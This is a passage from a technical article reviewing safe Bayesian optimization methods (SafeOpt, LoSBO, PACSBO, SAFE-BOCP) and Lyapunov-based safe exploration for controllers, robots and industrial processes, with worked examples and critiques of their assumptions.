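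A wrong length scale makes the problem worse. If it is too long, the integral may be infinite, and then no norm bound is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues tested this kind of error with Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential. They gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long and a norm that was correct only for the true length scale. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function's rate of unsafe runs cannot be lower than the average.

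Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as long as safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice.

### LoSBO: safety from a slope and a noise bound

SafeOpt already assumes a Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues noticed that this constant, combined with a bound on the noise, is enough to certify settings without any help from the GP. Their algorithm is called LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. Suppose the system has just tried $x_{t-1}$ and measured $y_{t-1}$. LoSBO then enlarges the certified safe set as follows:

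$$S_t=S_{t-1}\cup\{x\in D:\ y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\ge h\}$$

$E$ is the largest possible measurement error. In the example near the beginning, a score 3 points above the threshold and a slope limit of 10 certified every setting within 0.3 units. With $E=0.2$, the distance shrinks to 0.28.

The proof that every certified setting is safe takes one line. Assume that everything in $S_{t-1}$ is safe, which is true at the start because the seeds are. If $x$ is a newly certified setting, then

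$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x_{t-1})-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\ \ge\ y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\ \ge\ h$$

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the noise bound, and the third is the rule itself. So everything in $S_t$ is safe too, and the argument repeats for every later round. Because the argument doesn't involve probability, LoSBO never makes an unsafe trial if the two bounds are true, whereas SafeOpt's theorem allows a failure with probability $\delta$.

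The rest of SafeOpt is unchanged, including the GP and the rule for selecting the next trial. But the GP now only guides the choice of trials within a set that was certified without it. The multiplier 2, which was dangerous in SafeOpt, is now a setting that an engineer can adjust freely, even halfway through a run.

In the million runs behind the table, LoSBO made no unsafe trial and almost always started exploring. It also found better settings than SafeOpt did when given a correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues repeated the comparison with other ways of generating functions, giving each algorithm 20 trials per run, and LoSBO still performed better. They suspect that its narrow, overoptimistic intervals help it find good settings quickly. In SafeOpt, the same intervals could have led to unsafe trials.

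Two features of these tests favoured LoSBO. The researchers always gave it a correct Lipschitz constant, computed from the function itself, so the zero in the table confirms the proof but does not show how LoSBO behaves when the constant is too low. In the 20-trial comparison, they also drew the seed from the safe interval around the function's maximum, so the algorithm never had to find a way around an unsafe region.

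The simpler certificate also makes the safe set easier to search. SafeOpt has to check a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three adjustable parameters. LoSBO's certified safe set is a collection of balls around past trials, and ordinary optimization software can search each ball separately. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB does this, choosing the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. It performed slightly worse than LoSBO with one parameter, and the researchers also ran it on test functions with up to ten parameters.

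### What can now be tested safely

The earlier score of 3.6, where the GP had predicted 1.58, counted against the kernel. Under SafeOpt, an engineer who responded by changing the kernel would also change the rule that decides which settings are safe. Because LoSBO separates the two jobs, the engineer can shorten the length scale, replace the kernel or discard the GP altogether without changing the certified safe set. A safe probe can therefore test the GP, and if the GP fails, the search loses only some efficiency.

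LoSBO has no such protection against a wrong Lipschitz constant or noise bound. It would fail on the function that fell with slope $-3$ when the assumed limit was 1, just as SafeOpt did. LoSBO does not compare the slopes between its measurements with $L$, and like SafeOpt it never withdraws a certificate.

One detail of the design could serve as a test, though Fiedler and colleagues introduced it for another reason. If the noise can reach 0.01 and the engineer sets $E=0.01$, a safe setting just above the threshold may return a reading just below it, and an operator who sees the reading may press the emergency stop. To avoid such false alarms, the researchers set $E$ to twice the noise bound in their experiments. The proof then guarantees that every newly certified setting lies above the threshold by at least the noise bound, so a reading there can fall below the threshold only if at least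 one of the two assumptions is false. Such a reading would expose the problem, possibly while the setting was still safe. However, the safety margin is only as wide as the noise bound, and a function that drops steeply would pass through it between one trial and the next.

The separation also leaves LoSBO without a proof that it eventually finds a nearly optimal reachable setting. SafeOpt has such a proof, but it depends on the GP and the safe set working together, and Fiedler and colleagues could not adapt it to LoSBO. If the GP's intervals are too narrow, for instance, LoSBO may wrongly conclude that a setting can't be the best or can't lead to new ones, and stop looking there. The researchers suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they never came across one. A wrong GP can still make LoSBO settle for a poor result, but it can't cause an unsafe trial.

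### Safety in practice

Engineers mostly use the older method. The September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues reports that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization use a constant multiplier, and notes that this may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. The most common kernel is a fairly rough Matérn with short length scales.

For ordinary Bayesian optimization, the review recommends estimating hyperparameters from the data during the run, because good values are hard to fix in advance, and using mild prior assumptions to keep them within sensible ranges. This advice conflicts with what safe exploration requires. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which re-estimating the hyperparameters of a SafeOpt variant led to safety violations. LoSBO removes the conflict because its hyperparameters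 do not affect safety.

Menn and colleagues tried this while tuning the steering controller of a self-driving car, extending LoSBO to handle two safety constraints. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. It also had to remain steady when the software suddenly added a false position error of 1 metre on a straight at about 55 km/h. They counted the car as steady if it turned about its vertical axis at no more than 0.2 radians per second.

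In simulation, they ran each method 100 times from the same starting controller. Re-estimating the hyperparameters did not endanger safety, but it didn't help much. The quality of the final controller varied more, and only one set-up improved, and only slightly. The SafeOpt variant they used for comparison, with its customary multiplier, caused no violations in these simulations. A heuristic can work well when the kernel happens to suit the problem, but that success doesn't show that the kernel will suit the next problem.

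The researchers then tuned one parameter on a real car, an Opel Astra, over 15 trials and improved performance by 70%. Starting from a setting found in that run, they tuned all three parameters over 13 trials and gained a further 28%. Neither run violated a safety constraint.

The Lipschitz constants for the car came from simulation and expert judgement. In the first run, the constant for the path constraint was 4, with the parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1. This assumes that moving the parameter across its entire range changes the car's largest deviation from the path by at most 4 metres. A steering engineer can at least argue about such a claim, which is the main advantage of a Lipschitz constant over the RKHS norm. The constant is still a judgement, and Stenger and colleagues describe finding a valid bound as "not trivial". For the steadiness constraint, Menn and colleagues used 3 in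 the simulations but a less cautious 1.5 on the real car, where a mistake would have been more serious.

During the test drives, faults in the communication protocol gave the algorithm some false measurements, which influenced the optimization. The researchers recovered the correct values from the car's logs only afterwards. They consider it a strength of the method that it coped. But the proof assumes that every reading is within $E$ of the true value, and a single reading that is far too high can lead LoSBO to certify unsafe settings for the rest of the run. LoSBO has no step to detect such a reading.

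## Replacing the guessed smoothness bound: estimates from data and conformal prediction

LoSBO replaces the RKHS norm with a slope limit supplied by the engineer. Other researchers keep the norm but try to estimate it during the run. A third approach assumes nothing about the function's smoothness and, in exchange, allows a limited number of unsafe trials.

### What measurements reveal about the norm

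If the measurements $y$ are exact and have kernel matrix $K$, the function's norm is at least $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, as in the earlier calculation with scores of 2 and 3.6. This bound is the norm of the noise-free GP's posterior mean, which has the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measurements.

For two settings with correlation 0.8, the expression under the root is $(y_1^2+y_2^2-1.6\,y_1y_2)/0.36$. Suppose the safety threshold is −1.5, so scores of 1 and −1 are both safe. If two trials give those scores, the norm is at least 3.16, and an engineer who had assumed a bound of 2 learns that it is false. If both scores are 1, the norm is at least 1.05, which is consistent with a bound of 2 but doesn't rule out any larger norm.

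More data would not change this. For any untried setting $z$, the function space contains a function that is zero at every tried setting but not at $z$. Adding a multiple of it to $f$ can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any measurement. Moving the posterior mean at $z$ by $d$ in this way adds at least $d^2/\sigma^2(z)$ to its squared norm.

With scores of 1 and 1 again and a squared exponential kernel, the model predicts 0.86 at a point $z$ half a step beyond the second setting, with a standard deviation of 0.205. If the true function's norm is at most 2, its value at $z$ is at least 0.45, far above the threshold. But a function with a norm of 14 passes through the same two scores and falls to −2 at $z$.

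The lower bound rises towards the true norm as measurements fill the domain. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) use the speed of this rise to estimate the norm. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and record $h$, the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest measurement. Then they fit the curve $c-c'h^{\beta}$ to the squared lower bounds and take $\sqrt{c}$ as the estimate. Their theory supports this method for Matérn and similar kernels, provided the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They knew of no earlier estimator that was both reliable and theoretically well founded.

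Their method needs noise-free measurements and safe access to the function everywhere. These conditions are realistic if the function is, for example, a control law that a computer can evaluate offline. A system exploring a real machine can't shrink $h$ to zero, because it must leave a gap in its measurements wherever the machine is unsafe.

### A probable upper bound from random functions

Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues developed two algorithms that estimate an upper bound on the unknown function's norm during safe exploration. Both *PACSBO* and its successor in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* generate random functions that fit the data so far, then use those functions' norms in the estimate.

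Each random function is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps. The experiments with PACSBO use 100 bumps per function, and those with its successor usually use 500. Some bumps are centered at the settings already tried, with heights that make the function match the measurements up to noise. The others have random positions and random heights, with the heights usually between −1 and 1. After only a few trials, the random functions differ greatly between the measurements, and many have large norms. As data accumulate, they come to resemble the true function.

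PACSBO averages the norms of the random functions and adds a margin because it has drawn only finitely many. In an example where the true norm was 1, the bound was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The bound holds with a stated probability if the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. The paper acknowledges that this condition can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements.

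The successor discards some of the random functions with the largest norms and takes the largest remaining norm as its bound $B$. It justifies this with the *scenario approach*, a theory from control engineering about how well a solution fitted to random cases holds in a new case. If the true norm is one more draw from the same distribution, and nearly all the draws lie below $B$, then the true norm probably does too. The user chooses $\gamma$, the accepted probability that the bound is too low, and $\kappa$, the accepted probability that an unlucky set of random functions raises the first probability above $\gamma$. From $m$ functions, the algorithm may discard those with the $r$ largest norms as long as $P(X\le r)\le\kappa$, where $X$ is the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\gamma$. The researchers used $m=1000$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.01$,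 which allows the algorithm to discard about 78 functions. A neural network also estimates the norm and can raise $B$, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

The algorithm puts $B$ into the usual formula for the multiplier. It also uses $B$ in place of a Lipschitz constant, since a bound on the norm limits how much the function can differ between two settings. With $\delta=0.01$ for the measurement noise, the theorem guarantees that all trials are safe with probability at least $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%, which is low for a machine that must never fail.

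Even this figure is doubtful for a whole run. In the proof, the algorithm keeps the smallest bound it has found so far. Each new estimate has up to a 10% chance of being too low, so the smallest of thirty can be too low more often than any single one. The proof doesn't convincingly rule this out.

The researchers compared PACSBO and its successor with SafeOpt on artificial functions, giving SafeOpt a norm that was too high or too low by a factor of five. SafeOpt explored slowly when the norm was too high, and in the later comparison it missed the optimum. It made unsafe trials when the norm was too low. PACSBO and its successor stayed safe in these examples.

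In one of them, PACSBO also had a bad setting, which limited its random bumps to a height of 0.04. According to the paper, the bound may then come from a neural network alone, which makes the statistical guarantee nearly meaningless.

The successor also adjusted controllers for six simulated systems, including a lunar lander and an eight-jointed walking robot. The researchers had trained the controllers in one simulation and then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind. The algorithm improved all six without an unsafe trial, while SafeOpt with a small assumed norm repeatedly crashed the lander.

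The researchers tuned two controller gains on a physical Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. PACSBO explored with 15 samples and its successor with 30 iterations, and neither caused a failure.

### Whether safe data could test the new assumption

The successor replaces the guessed norm with Assumption 2 of its paper. This assumption requires that in every round, given the data so far, the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution.

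The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The true function is fixed, and nobody has access to the natural process that produced it, so the assumption amounts to having an oracle that can draw from that process. By choosing how to generate random functions, they "impose a prior on f". They defend this by noting that SafeOpt's norm bound is also prior knowledge, and that their version at least lets data change the bound.

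The prior is concentrated on small norms. It uses 500 bumps of height between −1 and 1 with random signs, so the squared norm averages $500/3$ before there are any data, and a typical norm is about 13. The paper gives 500 as the maximum norm, which would require every bump to have its full height, the same sign and the same position. A true function with a norm of 100 would be practically impossible under this prior, yet its first few safe measurements might look ordinary.

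The researchers can test some of the prior from inside the certified safe set. Before each trial, the random functions give a range of predictions for the result. If results kept falling outside that range, they would have evidence against the kernel or the assumed bump heights.

Comparing the norms themselves is less useful. With exact measurements, every random function passes through the data, so its norm is at least $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ however rough the data are. A fresh estimate of the upper bound therefore can't fall below this lower bound. An estimate kept from an earlier round can fall below it, which would prove the estimate wrong, but the algorithm doesn't check for this. It also keeps the smallest bound, so it can't raise $B$ when the data get rougher.

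The function's roughness outside the safe set is the hardest part to test. The researchers expect large norms precisely in unsafe regions, and they illustrate this with a system that multiplies its state by a number $a$ at every step. With $a=0.9999$, the state shrinks towards zero, and with $a=1.0001$, it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, the first state has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor. Measurements on the stable side could suggest a smooth function right up to the boundary.

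In response, they also estimate separate norms on small cubes around past trials, which reduces the influence of distant rough regions. But a cube that helps the safe set grow must extend past the set's edge, where the algorithm again has no data.

The researchers checked the statistics on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. The estimated bound was too low for two of them, well within the permitted 10%. However, these functions were also sums of random bumps, and the measurements came from all over the domain instead of a safe region. The check gives little evidence on whether a real machine's performance function resembles such a sum.

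### Two later changes to the assumptions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, again assume that the norm is known, and set it to 1 in all their experiments. They apply the scenario approach to the measurement noise instead. Their algorithm draws random noise values and uses the largest as a bound, so it can handle noise that varies between settings or occasionally produces extreme values. For a single function and the accuracy they chose, 71 draws are enough in the first round. In a simulation, the algorithm tuned a Franka robot arm for 200 iterations without a violation.

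This requires a noise distribution that a computer can sample from. An engineer can test the assumed distribution fairly directly by repeating a trial at a known safe setting and comparing the spread of the results with it. The noise may still be different at untried settings.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, drop the norm. They assume that the unknown function is a random sum of basis functions. The user chooses the basis functions and the distribution of their coefficients. The algorithm draws many such functions that fit the data, and at each setting it uses their lowest and highest values as the ends of its confidence interval. This also works for functions with jumps, which the usual kernels handle badly. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, the standard scenario rule required 21,338 random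 functions, while a refined rule required only 674 in its final round.

The paper describes the guarantees of the two earlier algorithms as marginal, meaning that they hold on average over a population of functions, not for each function separately. The new guarantee is also marginal. A method can have a low average failure rate and still fail often on a particular function, as the tests of SafeOpt with a wrong norm showed.

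The new theorem also covers only one trial at a time. At the 90% level used in the experiments, it would allow an average of two unsafe trials in a run of 20. The researchers again tuned two gains of the pendulum and had no violations in 20 iterations. Their three pendulum experiments used kernel length scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, with both gains scaled to the range 0 to 1. These choices remained fixed assumptions, and the 2026 paper leaves the effect of a wrong random model to future work.

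### Letting violations set the level of caution

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm whose safety guarantee holds for any constraint function. *Online conformal prediction* is a family of methods that widen or narrow a model's stated uncertainty according to how often its recent predictions have failed. SAFE-BOCP uses these methods to adjust the multiplier $\beta_t$, which SafeOpt sets without regard to its trial results.

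The user chooses the number of trials $T$ and the fraction $\alpha$ of them that may be unsafe. The algorithm tracks a running score $\Delta_t$, which starts below 1. After each trial, it updates the score:

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(e_t-a)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $a$ is an internal target somewhat below $\alpha$. The score determines the multiplier. At a score of 0 or less, the multiplier is 0, so the algorithm certifies every setting whose predicted mean is at or above the threshold. At 0.5 the multiplier is 0.67, and at 0.95 it is 1.96. At 1 or more it is infinite, and the certified safe set shrinks to the initial settings.

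Suppose $T=50$, $\alpha=0.3$, $\eta=2$ and the score starts at 0. The internal target is then about 0.28. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 1.45 and the next trial must use an initial setting. That trial is safe, so the score falls to 0.90 and the multiplier to 1.64. A second safe trial lowers the multiplier to 0.45, and a third returns it to 0.

The proof relies on this retreat. Whenever the score reaches 1, the next trial is safe and the score falls, so it can never exceed $1+\eta(1-a)$. Since every violation raises the score, this ceiling also limits the number of violations. Zhang and colleagues choose the internal target so that the limit comes to $\alpha T$:

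$$a=\frac{\alpha T-1-(1-\Delta_1)/\eta}{T-1}$$

This argument doesn't use the kernel or the norm, so the guarantee holds even if the GP is badly wrong. It does require that the initial settings are safe and that the system can detect whether a trial was unsafe. If the readings are noisy, the algorithm counts every reading below a raised threshold as a violation. To set that threshold, the user needs a bound on how often large errors occur, or noise samples to estimate one from. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

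In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave the GP a length scale three times too long and allowed up to 30% of the 50 trials to be unsafe. SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit throughout. SafeOpt, which is designed to allow no unsafe trials, exceeded 30% for much of the run, even though its norm bound was right for the correct kernel.

Another test was film recommendation, with 100 recommendations for each of ten users and any rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept unsafe recommendations within each limit tested. In a simulated chemical reactor, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because more noise makes its intervals wider.

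A tolerated failure rate suits film recommendations much better than drones, because the guarantee counts every violation equally, whether it is a slight dip below the threshold or a crash that destroys the drone.

SAFE-BOCP lets data correct one of SafeOpt's fixed assumptions, the width of the intervals, but the correction comes from unsafe trials. Every safe trial lowers the score by the same amount, whether or not the model predicted its result. In the example where the GP predicted 1.58 and the measured value was 3.6, the trial was safe, so SAFE-BOCP would become less cautious.

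### An allowed rate of zero

The theorem covers only rates above zero, because the formula for $a$ gives a negative internal target when $\alpha=0$. For 50 trials, $\eta=2$ and a starting score of 0, the target is about −0.03, so the score rises by 0.06 after every safe trial. After 17 safe trials the score passes 1, and from then on the algorithm uses only the initial settings. During those 17 trials the multiplier is finite, starting at 0, and nothing guarantees that the trials are safe.

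Starting with an infinite multiplier would guarantee zero violations, but the system would never try anything new. This agrees with Sui and colleagues' remark that safe exploration is hopeless without assumptions about the function.

Very small positive rates have the same problem, although the theorem is meant to cover them. In a run of 50 trials, a limit of 1% allows no unsafe trials, but the first trial may be unsafe. The proof requires $a \ge 0$, which with these values means an allowed rate of at least 3%.

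## Lyapunov functions: exploring a pendulum without letting it fall

Allowing a few failures does not help a machine that cannot get up after a fall. Such a machine also needs a finer certificate than SafeOpt's, because SafeOpt gives each controller setting only one score for a whole trial. A balancing robot has to be safe at every moment, including when it tries something new. Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to prove this for machines whose behaviour they know. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method to machines whose behaviour is partly unknown.

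### A ball in a bowl

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom, unless it starts fast enough to fly over the rim. The bottom's *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the ball will come to rest there. A state includes both position and velocity, because even a ball at the bottom can escape if it is moving fast enough.

The ball's energy is enough to separate the two cases. Friction keeps reducing it, so a ball that starts with less energy than it needs to reach the rim will never get there.

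A Lyapunov function $v$ plays the role of energy in other systems. It is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. Let $f(x,a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $x$, and let the policy $\pi$ choose the action in each state. The *decrease condition* is

$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x)$$

If $f$ is Lipschitz continuous and the condition holds at every state in the level set $\mathcal V(c)=\{x: v(x)\le c\}$ except the goal, then the whole level set belongs to the region of attraction. A step that lowers $v$ cannot leave $\mathcal V(c)$, so the condition applies again at the next state and at every state after that.

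This means we can check single steps instead of reasoning about the indefinite future. But the check has to succeed at every state in the level set, and no system will visit them all.

### Certifying a region with a Gaussian process

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the system's behaviour into two parts:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)=h(x_t,a_t)+g(x_t,a_t)$$

The function $h$ is an approximate model derived from physics, and $g$ is its unknown error, which a GP learns from measurements. The researchers take the Lyapunov function as given and assume an initial policy that works in some small region around the goal.

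They write that safe learning of this kind is "impossible without further assumptions", because the algorithm has to draw conclusions about states it has not visited, which a discontinuous system would not allow. They therefore assume that $h$, $g$ and the policy all have Lipschitz constants. Their other assumption is the well-calibrated model mentioned near the beginning. In symbols, its prediction $\mu_n$ and uncertainty $\sigma_n$ after $n$ measurements must satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

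$$\|f(x,a)-\mu_n(x,a)\|_1\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,a)$$

for all $x$, $a$ and $n$.

Any model with this property would suffice for safety. For a GP, the property follows from a bound on the RKHS norm of $g$, so the engineer again has to guess that number. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) had shown that the norm bound also implies a Lipschitz constant for $g$. The engineer can therefore derive both the intervals and the Lipschitz constant from one guess, but if that guess is too low, the intervals are too narrow and the continuity margin is too small.

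The algorithm next turns the prediction into an interval for the next Lyapunov value. If $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$, the interval is

$$Q_n(x,a)=\big[\,v(\mu_{n-1}(x,a))\pm L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x,a)\,\big]$$

As in SafeOpt, the theoretical version intersects this interval with all earlier ones for the same state and action. The upper end of the intersection is denoted $u_n(x,a)$.

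A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid in which every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. At each grid point it demands more than a simple decrease:

$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,\qquad L_{\Delta v}=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v$$

The extra margin covers the states between grid points. Moving a distance $\tau$ away from a grid point changes the policy's action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, and the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. Multiplying the latter by $L_v$ bounds the change in the Lyapunov value of the next state, and the final $L_v$ term accounts for the change in $v(x)$.

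The certified safe set is the largest level set $\mathcal V(c_n)$ in which every grid point passes. The theoretical algorithm also chooses the policy that makes this set as large as possible. Under the two assumptions, the set lies inside the true region of attraction after every update, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In a made-up example, a cart should return to a point on a track, and $v(x)$ is its distance from that point. All three Lipschitz constants are 1 and $\tau$ is 0.01, so the margin is 0.03. At a distance of 0.50, the model predicts that the cart will move to 0.40, give or take 0.05. The upper end, 0.45, is below 0.47 (0.50 minus the margin), so this state passes. At 0.80, the prediction is 0.70, give or take 0.12. The upper end is 0.82, so this state fails even though the cart would probably move closer. No state within 0.03 of the goal can pass, because the margin exceeds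 $v(x)$. There, the algorithm relies on the assumption that the initial policy is safe.

A safe probe is a state in $\mathcal V(c_n)$ together with an action for which $u_n(x,a)\le c_n$. The action may differ from the policy's choice and may even raise the Lyapunov value, provided the next state is still in the certified set. The policy can then bring the system back. The algorithm picks the safe probe with the widest interval.

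### The simulated pendulum

The researchers tested both versions of the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is too weak to bring the rod back up once it leans too far.

In the 2016 study, the pendulum was 0.5 metres long with a mass of 0.15 kg, and the motor could not recover it from beyond 30 degrees. The controller stayed the same throughout. The researchers deliberately gave the algorithm a poor linear model that ignored friction and understated the mass by 0.05 kg. The initial safe set covered angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second.

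Used alone, this physical model certified a region that included unsafe states. After 100 measurements, the algorithm certified a region that lay entirely inside the true safe region. The certified region was smaller than it could have been, partly because of the margin for the grid.

The 2017 version also improved the policy, which was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The physical model again ignored friction and underestimated the mass, and the policy computed from it could balance the pendulum only in a small region. The algorithm's Lyapunov function was an estimate of the total future cost from each state, which it already needed to improve the policy. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The policy performed much better, and the pendulum never fell.

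Unlike the theoretical algorithm, the practical one improved the policy by gradient descent, because finding the policy with the largest certified region is intractable. It then computed the region for the resulting policy. It also enlarged the region using the GP's intervals directly, without the slower expansion by Lipschitz constants that the proof of full exploration uses, so that proof no longer applied. Finally, it replaced the global Lipschitz constant of $v$ with local ones, which are equally valid and less cautious.

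Unlike these changes, fixing $\beta_n$ at 2 endangers safety. The researchers did this because the theoretical intervals were too conservative. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than at all states jointly. The Lyapunov argument needs it to hold at all of them, since a single state where it fails can lead out of the level set. Fiedler and colleagues later found that the same multiplier caused unsafe trials in SafeOpt.

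The errors in the experiments were also ones the method was designed to correct. A wrong mass and missing friction are part of $g$, which the GP learns, and the researchers chose kernels to suit these errors. The pendulum experiment shows that safe data can correct a bad physical model, but neither study tried a kernel that was wrong for the task.

### What one step can refute

Each probe produces a next state that can be compared with the prediction. In the cart example, the model predicted that the cart would move from 0.50 to somewhere between 0.35 and 0.45. If it lands at 0.48, that is evidence against the calibration assumption, even though the cart moved closer to its goal. If it lands at 0.52, the decrease claim is also false at 0.50.

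For a certified state, the upper end of the interval lies below $v(x)$ by more than the margin. A Lyapunov value above its interval therefore reveals the model's error even if it is still below $v(x)$, and a value that fails to fall always lies outside its interval. If the certified set extends to 0.60, neither landing takes the cart out of it, so an attentive engineer could discover the error before any harm occurs. The policy's ordinary steps provide the same test as it drives the system to the next probe. Exploratory actions can test only the prediction, because the certificate allows them to raise $v$.

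The published algorithm adds the measurement to the GP and continues without making either comparison. A quadrotor method, by contrast, refits its safety bounds after a failed check.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, check the certificate at run time. They point out that no finite run can prove a system unstable, since the system might still settle later, but a single step can violate the decrease condition. Their monitor flags steps that violate the condition, and a learning program uses them to retrain both the policy and the Lyapunov function until the monitor finds no more violations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee a correct certificate without assumptions about the system's dynamics.

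A successful step has the same limitation. Suppose the cart starts at 0.50 and lands at 0.45, as the model allows. With the assumed constants, a cart starting at 0.51 can land no further out than 0.47. If $L_f$ is really 5, it could land at 0.55, further from the goal than it started. The measurement at 0.50 fits both cases, and only the continuity assumption excludes the second.

Other assumptions are easier to test. The 2016 method requires that the pendulum, once upright and still, stays there when the motor applies no torque. If the mounting is slightly tilted, the pendulum will start to lean while deep inside the safe region, where the controller can easily correct it.

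Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes his algorithms as acting "safely with respect to their internal uncertainties". This describes the guarantee exactly, so we need to check whether those uncertainties are accurate.

### An industrial controller with measured coverage

The grid limits the pendulum method to small systems. With 100 grid points per dimension, the pendulum's two state variables require 10,000 points, while six variables would require a trillion. Later methods check less at a time. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), for instance, plans a few steps toward uncertain states and applies safety constraints to the planned path.

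Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, check only the current state. They start with a linear approximation of an industrial process, $Ax+Bu$, where $u$ is the control input, and a GP learns the remainder while the process runs. At every step, the controller looks for an input that satisfies

$$\nabla V(x)^\top\big(Ax+Bu+\mu_t(x)\big)+\beta_t\sigma_t(x)\|\nabla V(x)\|+\lambda V(x)\le 0$$

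Here $V$ is a quadratic Lyapunov function and $\lambda$ sets how fast it must decrease. The second term accounts for the worst error that the GP's interval allows. The certified set contains every state for which such an input exists.

The safety theorem assumes that the GP's intervals contain the true values, that the linear controller stabilizes the linear model, and that the errors from measuring the state and working in discrete time have known bounds. The theorem covers only steps that meet the decrease condition. In practice, the controller may exceed the limit at a penalty so it always has an input to apply.

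The proof is only a sketch, and it also appears to have a gap. A step that lowers $V$ stays within a level set, but the certified set need not be a level set, so the next state might not have a suitable input.

Tonini and colleagues also measured the *coverage* of the model's intervals, the share of test points at which the interval contains the true value. Most studies leave this out. Their first test system had two state variables and a quadratic term missing from the linear model. In the first three of twelve rounds of exploration, the intervals should have contained the true value at 95% of the test points but did so at 37%. From the fourth round on, they contained it at every test point. The certified set grew by about 28% over the twelve rounds, and the system never violated a constraint.

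The controller explored for three rounds and nothing went wrong, even though its intervals were badly overconfident and its model was wrong about most of its test points. The safety record therefore did not show that the model was accurate. The controller may have stayed safe because it used a wider multiplier than a 95% interval does, and because of its worst-case condition, which the researchers describe as conservative.

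They also compared kernels on the same system, using identical data for each:

| Kernel | Coverage of 95% intervals | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 34.0% | 0.912 | 571.4 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 27.0% | 0.554 | 550.6 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 74.5% | 0.762 | 566.0 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 100.0% | 1.000 | 580.8 |

The polynomial kernel matches the missing term exactly, but an engineer would not normally know to choose it. Among the other three, the squared exponential kernel predicts best and has the highest marginal likelihood, the usual score for choosing a kernel, but its intervals miss the true value about two times in three. An engineer who relied on either prediction accuracy or marginal likelihood would have chosen it over the Matérn 5/2 kernel, whose intervals contain the true value more than twice as often.

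The second test was a simulation of three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level dropped to 44.8% without the safety condition, but there were no violations with it in five rounds lasting about 2,000 seconds. Coverage again depended on the kernel. For the second tank, it was 54.3% with the squared exponential kernel and 99.9% with Matérn 3/2.

The researchers propose a remedy that uses only safe data. Before a run, an engineer measures coverage on data that the GP has not seen and multiplies $\sigma_t$ by the factor that raises coverage to 95%. SAFE-BOCP, by contrast, becomes more cautious only after an unsafe trial. Rescaling $\sigma_t$ is optional in the published algorithm, although Tonini and colleagues warn that safety depends critically on calibration and recommend checking it regularly.

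Even with 95% coverage, the interval can be wrong at one test point in twenty, but the theorem requires it to be right wherever the system may go. Researchers can place test points anywhere in a simulation. On a real plant, they only have held-out data from states that the process has already visited safely, so they can't measure coverage outside the certified set.

### Handing control back to a cautious policy

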